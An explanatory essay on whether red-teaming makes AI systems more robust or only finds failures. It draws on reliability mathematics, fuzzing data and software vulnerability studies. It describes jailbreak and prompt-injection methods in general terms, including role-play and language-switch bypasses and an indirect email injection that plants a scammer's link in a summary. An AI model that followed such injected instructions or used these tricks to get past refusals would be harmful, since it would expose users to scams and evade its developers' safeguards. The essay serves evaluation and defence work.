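# Does red-teaming make AI systems more robust over time, or does it only find failures?

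## What does red-teaming do, and what would count as solving the problem?

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The attackers may be people or automated tools. In artificial intelligence, the usual target is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write replies and, increasingly, to operate software for people. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons. A red team tries to get the forbidden help anyway, or to make the model leak private data, insult its users or follow a stranger's instructions.

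It is less clear what happens after red-teaming finds a failure. The developer may fix only that failure, fix similar failures too, or make the system harder to attack in general. Test scores can be much the same in all three cases.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. In an early example from computer security, US Air Force officers Karger and Schell (1974, *Multics Security Evaluation*) analyzed the vulnerabilities of Multics, an operating system that many users shared. By the 1980s, the National Security Agency had red teams probing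 classified systems.

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* describes an early period of "penetrate and patch", in which analysts looked for flaws and tried to remove them, but more always seemed to appear. Some repairs introduced new flaws, and some flaws could not be removed because the system depended on them.

Two papers from 2022 applied the method to language models on a large scale. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to attack another. The attacking model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and an automated classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. The team then trained the attacker with rewards for provoking offensive answers. Its success rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the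 chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The attacker was mostly exploiting one weakness, so the higher success rate was poor evidence of how many different weaknesses the chatbot had.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with and without safety measures. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and the team used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harm. The team then used the scores to pick the least harmful of sixteen draft replies and, separately, to train the chatbot itself. Both methods made replies less harmful on average, but some conversations were still very harmful. The team saw no attacks that asked for a malicious program, even though the models had been trained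 partly on computer code. When staff tried the models informally, they also found a kind of attack missing from the released data, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character.

By 2024, "AI red-teaming" had mostly come to mean this sort of testing with prompts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) noticed the shift at DEF CON, a hacker conference where computer security people still used the phrase for breaking into networks.

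### The vocabulary of attack

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a museum chatbot might be trained not to reveal the answers to the children's treasure hunt. It refuses when a visitor asks for them outright, but it may reveal them if the visitor asks for a bedtime story in which a wise owl solves the hunt. If asking for an owl story also got the chatbot to do most of the other things it should refuse, the request would be a *universal jailbreak*.

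*Prompt injection* means placing text in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the user types the instructions, for instance by telling a translation app to write a limerick instead of translating. In indirect injection, someone hides them in a web page, an email or the output of a tool. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant puts the scammer's link into its summary, even though the user has done nothing unusual. The attack works because language models often struggle to tell instructions from the data they are supposed to process.

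*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. If the owl story extracts 12 of 40 treasure-hunt answers on the first try, the ASR is 30%. The *attack budget* is the number of attempts and the time, computing power or money the attacker may use. An ASR means very little without a stated budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a request that gets through 1% of the time. Over 392 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 responses per request and another scored 31% with a single response.

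A person or program also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges over the same replies. For Llama 3, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.9% under one judge and 7.7% under another. The second judge had counted many refusals as successful attacks, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. A developer who switched from the second judge to the first between two versions could report a fourfold improvement even if the model had not changed.

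A *static attack set* is a fixed list of known attacks that testers replay unchanged, while an *adaptive attack* changes in response to the particular defense. If the museum blocks every message containing the word "owl", the old owl stories all fail, but an adaptive attacker can write about a badger instead. Ganguli and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed prompts and live attackers. A preamble of sample conversations, meant to make the model helpful and harmless, had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. It made no discernible difference against live crowdworkers, possibly because the fixed prompts were milder.

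*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The museum would collect the owl stories, pair each with a polite refusal and train the chatbot on the pairs. It would then have to test whether the chatbot also refuses the badger. Much of the disagreement about the value of red-teaming is about whether this training also works against attacks that weren't included in it.

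### Finding a problem and solving it

*Problem discovery* means showing that a particular failure exists. *Problem solving* means changing the system so that a whole kind of failure becomes impossible, rarer or harder to cause. A *patch* deals only with one known failure or close copies of it.

According to CSET (2025), red-teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it." Red-teaming can prove with a single successful attack that a system has a weakness, but it can't prove that the system has none, however many attacks fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

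Some of the disagreement is about what "red-teaming" means. Ganguli and colleagues define it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them, so their definition includes the repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. Under that definition, red-teaming cannot make a system more robust by itself, and any improvement depends on what the product teams do next.

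Suppose a red team has shown that the email assistant will pass on a scammer's link. The developer has roughly these options:

- Block the input, for instance by discarding any email with the offending sentence. This takes an afternoon, and a reworded sentence will probably get through.
- Train the model on the attack and on variations of it. This may cover rewordings, and perhaps other tricks as well.
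- Redesign the product so that summaries never contain live links. A hidden instruction then cannot deliver a clickable link, whatever its wording, but users lose the legitimate links too.
- Delay the release, or cancel it.
- Do nothing. This can be reasonable when the harm is small. It is also what happens when nobody is responsible for the fix.

Real findings lead to a mix of these responses. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training text. They suggested deleting such material before training the next version, blocking certain phrases, and rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes turning findings into automated tests that the company can rerun on later models. These tests catch an old failure if it returns, but they have the limits of any static attack set. Majumdar and colleagues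 argue that red-teaming is merely performative unless organizations track each issue, rank it, fix it, and then check that the fix has not caused a new problem.

### Three meanings of "more robust"

A system can become more robust over time in three senses: fewer known attacks work on it, new testers find new attacks less often, or successful attacks take more effort, skill or money. The last lesson in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They favor repeated rounds of breaking and fixing, and think of security as making attacks require more resources.

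The three can change independently. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries and the developer limits each user to ten messages a day, an attacker with one account needs ten days on average instead of an afternoon, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

A toy example makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a chatbot has ten separate weaknesses, and any attack aimed at an open weakness succeeds. Testers send 100 attacks, of which 75 succeed through three easily found weaknesses, five succeed through the other seven, and 20 fail. The developer fixes the three easy weaknesses perfectly, and the testers send another 100 attacks in the same proportions.

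| | Before | After three repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, one try each | 80% | 5% |
| Weaknesses still open | 10 | 7 |
| Average tries to first success, choosing at random from the same mix | 1.25 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one success in 50 random tries | almost 100% | 92% |
| Tries needed by someone who knows one of the seven | 1 | 1 |

The measured ASR has fallen by a factor of sixteen, so a casual attacker needs sixteen times as many tries on average, which is a real gain. But someone prepared to make fifty tries still succeeds nine times out of ten. A methodical attacker who knows the ten kinds of weakness and tries each in turn needs at most four tries, because only three have been fixed. If the developer had replayed only the 75 attacks on the easy weaknesses, the ASR would have dropped to a misleading zero.

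Real systems may be easier to secure than this toy system, because several weaknesses can share one cause. A single repair then closes them all, including some that nobody had found. Real systems may also be harder to secure, because products change and each change can introduce new weaknesses. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical treatment of attackers and defenders, allows for an attack surface that keeps expanding, where a defender may eventually protect against any given attack yet never be protected against all of them at once. Suppose the developer of the toy system closes the oldest weakness every month and an update adds a new one. Each weakness is closed within about ten months, but the system still has ten on any given day.

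### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater makes people feel safer without making them much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that red-teaming comes close to this when companies and officials offer it as the answer to every risk. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but didn't specify who should do it, with what resources, or what should happen afterward.

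A review of six publicly reported exercises, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the models attacked at DEF CON in 2023, found that all of them uncovered problematic behavior but none led to a decision not to release the model. Details of the fixes were often missing, and because there was no standard for reporting improvements, outsiders often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with the problem.

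In a follow-up, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with one attacking model, varying the instructions but not the attack method. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they spelled out a definition of harm. An organization could therefore make its results look better by rewriting the instructions.

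The usual reply is that red-teaming is useful even before anyone fixes anything, because it turns unknown risks into known ones. Chouldechova and colleagues strongly criticize comparisons of attack success rates, but they exempt exercises that serve as an "existence proof" and bring up "unknown unknowns". Feffer and colleagues concede that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A developer who knows about a flaw can restrict a feature, warn customers or decide what to work on next. Majumdar and colleagues add that an organization can benefit from knowing about a risk even when it chooses not to address it.

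This reply seems right about discovery. Cancelled releases are also a crude measure, since a developer who has fixed a flaw has no reason to cancel, and six publicly reported cases cannot show what companies did in private. But much of the complaint concerns what happens after discovery, which the reply barely addresses. A developer who wants credit for a repair has to say what changed and show how the new version holds up against attacks that weren't used in making the repair. Otherwise, a regulator who reads that the company has "mitigated" a problem cannot tell whether the company solved it or only patched it.

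## What do the failures found say about the failures left?

The *residual failure rate* is how often a system still fails after its developer has fixed every failure that a red team reported. Engineers who build aircraft controls and telephone exchanges have worried about this rate for decades, since they also need to know about the faults they haven't found and repaired. Their mathematics is fairly simple, and much of it applies to chatbots.

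### How the failure rate falls

Take a system with many faults. Fault number i makes the system fail rᵢ times per hour of testing on average, at random moments, and the developer removes it the first time it shows. The chance that it is still there after t hours is exp(−rᵢt), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. A fault that is still there contributes rᵢ failures an hour. Adding up all the faults gives the expected residual failure rate:

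Σ rᵢ · exp(−rᵢt)

How fast this falls depends on how much the rates differ. If N faults all have the same rate r, the sum is N · r · exp(−rt), which falls exponentially. For example, a hundred faults that each appear once in 100 hours on average together cause one failure an hour at the start. After 1,000 hours of testing and repair, the chance that any of them remains is below 1%.

Now suppose the rates spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, so that as many faults show once in 10 to 100 hours as once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Let c be the number of faults for each factor of e in the rate. Then there are (c/r) dr faults with rates between r and r + dr, and the sum becomes an integral in which r cancels:

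∫ r · exp(−rt) · (c/r) dr = c ∫ exp(−rt) dr ≈ c/t

This is a *power law*, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. With c = 10, which means about 23 faults for each factor of ten, the two systems compare like this:

| Hours of testing and repair | Failures per hour, 100 faults with equal rates | Failures per hour, rates spread evenly, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
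| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.0001 |

In the second system, the average time between failures is always a tenth of the time already spent on testing. If its faults' failure rates range from one an hour to one in a billion hours, it starts with about 207 faults, and about 109 remain after 10,000 hours. At that point, about 90% of the remaining failures come from faults that each cause a failure once every 1,000 to 100,000 hours, which is within a factor of ten of the testing time. The same formula applies when testing is counted in attacks instead of hours. After 1,000 random attacks, with each new failure repaired, the next attack of the same sort has a 1% chance of success.

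Real software looks more like the second system. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) tries to explain a pattern that Adams measured in 1984 in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Each bug should follow the exponential rule, yet in a large system the chance that the next test fails falls only as c/t, where c is a constant. Brady, Anderson and Ball argue that many exponentials with very different rates add up to c/t. They expect a small system with only a few defects to improve exponentially.

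c/t fits Adams's data well but not perfectly. At low rates, the density of faults is proportional to 1/r, as c/t requires. At higher rates, it is closer to 1/r^1.5, and the integral then gives a failure rate that falls only as the inverse square root of testing time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. At the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, they estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. At the 130th, after 74,364 units, they estimated it at 1,054. Running time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. This is one program analyzed with one statistical model, though they report diminishing returns consistently in their other work.

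They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault can still be worth fixing, because across 10,000 installations it would cause about two errors a year, and a popular chatbot has far more users than that.

The same mathematics shows that testing and repair make a system more reliable, so long as the repairs work. A single fault's contribution to the expected failure rate, r · exp(−rt), is largest when r = 1/t, where it equals about 0.37/t. So N faults cannot leave an expected failure rate above about 0.37 · N/t, whatever their individual rates. For the system with 207 faults, that limit is 0.0076 failures an hour after 10,000 hours. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that Bishop and Bloomfield had published a similar result in 1996.

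Some engineers count each repair as removing only 0.85 of a fault, which doesn't change the shape of the curve. A repair that introduces a new fault is a bigger problem, because the new fault could be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired system for a long time and watch for failures.

### One attacker against a large team

The residual failure rate describes how often a user will stumble on a fault. An attacker searches on purpose and needs only one.

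Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who co-wrote *Murphy's law*, gave a numerical example of this in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). He imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours on average. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours has very little chance of finding that particular bug first.

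The arithmetic is correct. In a million hours, the defender's chance of finding any given bug is 1 − exp(−10⁶/10⁹), or 0.1%. The defender therefore finds about 1,000 of the million bugs, which leaves 999,000. Fixing those 1,000 raises the attacker's average search time from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

An earlier version, in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), is a story about an attacker, Paddy, and a defender, Brian. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. He can test for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian can draw on ten million hours of testing a year. Anderson writes that after a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high, because these inputs give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. Anderson also says Brian finds Paddy's bug after ten years,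 but the chance by then is only about 10%. The corrected numbers strengthen the argument that the attacker has the advantage.

All the bugs in this example have the same rate, so in theory the failure rate falls exponentially, but on a scale of a billion hours. To make the attacker's search ten times longer, the defender would have to test for 2.3 billion hours.

With evenly spread rates and c = 10, the system fails once in 100,000 hours after a million hours of testing and repair, so an attacker with 1,000 hours has a 1% chance of finding a failure. In Anderson's system, the same attacker has a 63% chance against a defender who has done the same amount of work. How much a large red team improves robustness therefore depends on whether it leaves behind a very large number of rare faults or only a few. Language models could resemble either system. There are endless ways to phrase a request,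 which suggests many faults, but many phrasings may work for the same underlying reason.

Better access helps the defender to a limited extent. Anderson shows that if bugs are λ times harder to find without the source code, outsiders who lack it meet a failure rate λ times lower than insiders who test with it. Red teams that can inspect a model's internals might have a similar advantage over attackers who can only send it messages. But in the million-bug system, even a hundredfold advantage only raises the chance of catching the attacker's bug from 0.1% to about 10%.

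Anderson considers several ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100,000 hours of testing to find one, but he can get those hours by recruiting 100 volunteers. Developers can also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly, although this makes applications harder to write. Finally, one repair may remove many bugs. If half of them are stack overflows (a kind of memory error), a new compiler might eliminate all of those, whereas removing half the bugs by random testing would take 693 million hours.

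### Estimating what the testers missed

To use c/t, a developer has to know c, and usually nobody does. Two other estimates need only the test results.

According to the *Good–Turing estimate*, the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is about the share of findings so far whose kind has turned up exactly once. Alan Turing developed the estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating a tester like an ecologist who counts species.

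Suppose testers of the museum chatbot collect 200 successful attacks and sort them into 30 kinds, such as bedtime stories, fake quizzes and requests in verse. If twelve of those kinds appear only once, the chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. This is because twelve of the 200 attacks would each have been of a new kind to someone who had seen only the other 199.

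The estimate is rough for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good–Turing to study errors about rarely mentioned facts, gives an error bound for independent samples. At 95% confidence, the bound is plus or minus 36 percentage points for 200 findings, and it takes about 257,000 findings to narrow it to one point. The bound holds for every possible mix of kinds of failure, so typical errors are smaller, but the 6% estimate is still imprecise.

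The system also has to stay the same while the testers count failures. If the developer fixes each kind of failure as soon as it is found, no kind can turn up twice. Testers who want to use Good–Turing should therefore record failures, including repeats, on a frozen version before repairs begin.

A team that has found no failures can count kinds of behavior instead. Any error would be a new kind of behavior, so, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out, an error can't be more likely than a new kind of behavior. If 100,000 test messages produce 20 kinds of reply that appear only once, the chance that the next message produces a new kind is about 20 in 100,000, so the chance that it causes an error is at most about 0.02%.

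The second estimate, the *rule of three*, also applies when testing finds no failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So after 3,000 random messages without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the chatbot gets a million messages a month, that still allows up to 1,000 failures in that time. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

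Littlewood and Strigini also reach a similar conclusion. In their model, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without a failure should give even odds that it will run that long again without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer can be 95% sure of only about 53 more. The usual target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see a billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years. Anyone who claims such reliability after a much shorter test must already have been confident in the program for other reasons.

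### When the attacker searches differently

Both estimates assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose the museum chatbot gives away every answer to anyone who writes in Welsh, and one test message in 10,000 is in Welsh. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 test messages include no Welsh. If they include none, and the testers see no other failures, they would put the failure rate below 0.1%. That would be correct for messages like theirs, where the true rate is 0.01%, but the chatbot would still fail every time a visitor wrote in Welsh.

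Good–Turing fails in the same way. If English speakers produced the 200 successful attacks, 6% is the chance that the next success will be of a new kind when it comes from an English speaker who works as they did. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) chooses among several sources of discoveries by making a separate Good–Turing estimate for each. A red team could do the same for its members. If one tester has 200 findings with four kinds seen once (2%), and another has 50 findings with 20 kinds seen once (40%), it probably makes sense to give the next week to the second tester.

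Software testers also face this problem. Brady and colleagues describe debugging teams that quickly reach diminishing returns, before the next tester finds important bugs almost at once. They conclude that a tester's measurements are almost no guide to how a program will perform for a customer who uses it differently. They recommend that different testers work in parallel, so that each finds bugs more often. Anderson adds that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release.

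Developers can estimate accidental failures reasonably well by making test messages resemble ordinary traffic. This doesn't work for attacks, because attackers look for whatever the tests left out. A low failure rate on random messages gives no upper limit on how well the best available attack works.

### What the next discovery costs

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what makes it crash. It is probably the closest thing in ordinary software to automated red-teaming, and there is far more data on it. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analyzed more than four CPU-years of runs on almost 300 open-source programs.

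More computing power made it much faster to find the same vulnerabilities. On one set of 25 programs, 512 times the computing power cut the time needed from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But finding more vulnerabilities in the same time required exponentially more machines, because each doubling of their number added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities.

The c/t model predicts that if fault rates are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the number of faults found grows with the logarithm of the effort. Each doubling of effort then adds about 0.69 · c faults. With c = 10, that is about seven more faults, whether the testers go from 100 hours to 200 or from one million to two million.

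Böhme and Falk use a hypothetical case to show how much more computing it takes to find new bugs. Google no longer finds any bugs by fuzzing for a month on 25,000 machines, so it moves to 2.5 million machines and finds five new critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month.

This is more encouraging for a well-funded defender than Anderson's example, but the defender still isn't completely protected. If the rates are spread evenly, an attacker who matches Google's 2.5 million machines for a month finds 0.75 new bugs on average, and has about an even chance of finding at least one. An attacker with a tenth as many machines has about a 10% chance.

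These results rest on several assumptions. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by taking recorded runs and dividing the times by two, four, eight and so on. This treats them as one very fast machine that loses no time to coordination, so real machines would do worse. To explain the pattern, they modeled fuzzing as random draws in which each fault has a fixed chance of turning up. Their simulations spread those chances evenly over 32 doublings, which is essentially the assumption behind c/t. The rule fails if all the faults are equally likely or if only one is left. In those cases, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of a discovery until success becomes likely.

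Results for individual programs were also less regular than the overall pattern. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 simulated machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. For libxml2, a library that reads structured text, progress suddenly sped up partway through.

The model's most important assumption for red-teaming is that the method stays the same. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners on Twitter about the results, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, and that better tools can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format, for instance, achieves more with a fraction of the computing power. In the model, a new method changes how often each fault appears, so a fault that used to appear once in a billion hours may now appear once an hour. A red team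 that has stopped finding new failures may therefore learn more from a week with a different method than from another year with the old one. An attacker who adopts the new method before the red team does will be the first to find the failures it makes easy to find.

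## Has software become more secure as its bugs were found and fixed?

Public databases have recorded software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) since the 1990s. They often show when each flaw became known and which versions of a program had it. With some work, researchers can use these records to check whether finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer in the software.

### Rescorla's doubt

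The best-known skeptic is Rescorla, whose paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* was first presented in 2004, with an article version in 2005. He imagines a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher announces it, the maker releases a fix, but attackers read the announcement too, and many users take months to install the fix. C_pub is the resulting damage.

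If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no damage at all. But there is some probability p that a criminal finds the same flaw. The criminal then uses it in secret for a while, which does damage C_priv, until the flaw becomes public and does the damage C_pub as well. So announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret phase does a quarter as much damage as the public phase, p has to be above 80%.

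Rescorla estimated p from how quickly the number of remaining flaws falls. If a program has only a few flaws, someone else will probably find the same one soon, but two people will hardly ever find the same flaw if the number is practically endless, as in Anderson's million-bug example.

He took his data from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and looked at four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. In none of them did the rate of discovery show a statistically significant decline when he fitted a trend line. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Finally, he pooled all 1,391 usable flaws, even though he knew that this would make the decline look steeper than it was. The fitted curve implies that half of the flaws come to light within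 about 2.8 years. (The paper itself gives 2.5 years in one place and three and a half in another.)

This is weaker evidence against bug-finding than it may sound. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, but he did not show that the rate was constant. Seven of his eight straight-line fits sloped downward, and some samples were small. FreeBSD had only 39 flaws, which is too few to distinguish a slow decline from no decline. He also had no measure of how much effort went into searching. If twice as many people search, the number of discoveries can hold steady even as each flaw gets harder to find.

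He questioned only the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw. He thought that research into new kinds, or into automatic ways of finding them, might well be worthwhile.

### The reply from OpenBSD

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with a study of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. If even this system showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. OpenBSD also keeps a public record of every change to its code, so Ozment and Schechter could read earlier versions by hand to see when each flaw first appeared. This avoided a problem with ICAT, which often omitted old versions that had a flaw and so made the flaw look newer than it was.

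Ozment and Schechter tracked OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998. In that time people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter call these "foundational". At least 61% of the lines of code in the last version had not changed since 1998, so the old code's share of the vulnerabilities roughly matched its share of the code.

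Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. A standard test for trends, which Rescorla had also used, showed a statistically significant decline by the end of the sixth year. But progress was slow, since finding half of the foundational flaws took at least 2.6 years.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fit acceptably. In this model, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to one over time, much like the c/t rule for IBM's bugs. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024. They estimated that people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws by the end. It is hard to know how much to trust that figure, because the standard form of the model sets no limit on the total number of failures.

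Ozment and Schechter may have exaggerated the decline, because they had to count several secret flaws as one when an outside supplier fixed them in a single update. Like Rescorla, they could not properly measure the effort spent looking for flaws. But they also left out improvements that made flaws less harmful without removing them, such as tools that detect when an attack has overwritten part of the program's memory, so counting flaws probably understates how much safer OpenBSD became.

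The study is good evidence that old code improves as people repair it. It is weaker evidence that the whole product improved, because developers kept adding code. In the first seven release periods, people reported an average of 7.9 foundational flaws and 10.4 flaws of all ages. In the last eight, the averages were 4.0 and 8.4. Foundational reports fell by about half, but total reports fell by only a fifth because people reported more flaws in newer code.

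In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added the web browser Firefox. They found 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code mostly fell from one release to the next. The number per line of *new* code fluctuated without a clear trend, so the developers weren't reliably writing safer code than before.

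Part of the overall decline may not be real, because people have had much less time to find flaws in a release from 2019 than in one from 1999. A quarter of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than three years before a fix came out. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last few releases. The older part of the curve should be less affected, and it agrees with the earlier study.

### Would the attacker have found the same bug?

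A patch stops an attacker only if the attacker already knows about the flaw or would have found it later. Security researchers call it *rediscovery* when two parties find the same flaw independently. When a critic told Rescorla in 2004 that people tend to find the same bugs, he replied that how often this happens was an open question. Two studies from 2017 produced estimates that differ by a factor of two to four.

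For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private group's collection of more than 200 *zero-day exploits*, which are programs that use a flaw for which the maker has not yet released a fix. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years the collection covered. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

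Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at flaws reported to software makers and found that 12.7% overall had a second report from someone else.

| Software | Serious flaws | With a report from a second party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | not given here | 14% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | about 3.5% |

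These are corrected figures. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that the first version had relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

The studies' results differ mainly because they compare different people. Herr and colleagues compare people who all report flaws to the maker, often for a reward, and who may well use similar tools. Ablon and Bogart compare the public with a group that kept its flaws secret to use or sell them, and suggest that such groups look for different flaws and find them in different ways, for example by studying code by hand instead of fuzzing.

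The methods differ too. Herr and colleagues could count only second reports that arrived before the fix became public, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that, so their estimate is probably too low. Ablon and Bogart had reliable dates for only about 127 flaws. Herr and colleagues think it implausible that fewer than 1% of flaws are rediscovered within 90 days. But both estimates could be about right for the people they describe. If so, patching protects better against attackers who search the way defenders do than against specialists with their own methods.

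Easy flaws are also found more often. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for finding bugs, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% of flaws in the next most serious category.

With these estimates, Rescorla's formula still looks unfavorable to disclosure. Announcing a flaw is worthwhile only if secret attacks do more than about 3.6 times as much damage as public ones when p is 21.9%, or about 16 times as much when p is 5.76%. But these probabilities are for a single year, and p grows the longer a flaw stays secret. At the 40% that Ablon and Bogart found over 14 years, the required ratio falls to 1.5. The result also depends on how fast users install fixes. Rescorla pointed out that automatic updates would reduce C_pub and make disclosure look better, and phones and browsers now commonly update themselves.

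Low rediscovery is more of a problem when the attacker has other flaws in reserve. Suppose an attacker holds three flaws, each with a 5.76% chance of becoming public within a year. If these chances are independent, the attacker will lose all three in a year only about once in 5,000 times. At the Android rate, the attacker will lose all three about once in 100 times.

Widely shared tools could change these numbers. Herr and colleagues count two parties finding a flaw with the same fuzzer as rediscovery, and they note that criminals are more likely to use easily available tools. The same should be true of AI models that look for bugs. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will probably find more of the same flaws. Each patch would then be more valuable, but the software's maker would have less time to release it. Even in the 2017 data, more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome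 and Android came within about a month of the first report.

### Attackers return to repaired bugs

Attackers can sometimes exploit a variant of a flaw that has already been patched. Google's Project Zero looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software and studies zero-days that attackers have used. Stone (2022), a researcher on the team, counted 18 of them between January and mid-June 2022. About half were variants of vulnerabilities that the makers had already patched. According to SecurityWeek's *Google*, a news report on her findings, more thorough patching could have prevented nine of the 18. Four were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021, so attackers were using a new variant within about a year of the first fix.

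Full-year counts show the same problem. In 2020, variants of previously disclosed flaws made up 25% of the zero-days detected in use. In 2022, they made up more than 40% of the 41 detected, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*. The total had fallen from 69 the year before, but Stone warned against reading this as a clear win for security. These counts leave out undetected attacks, and familiar kinds of attack may be easier to detect.

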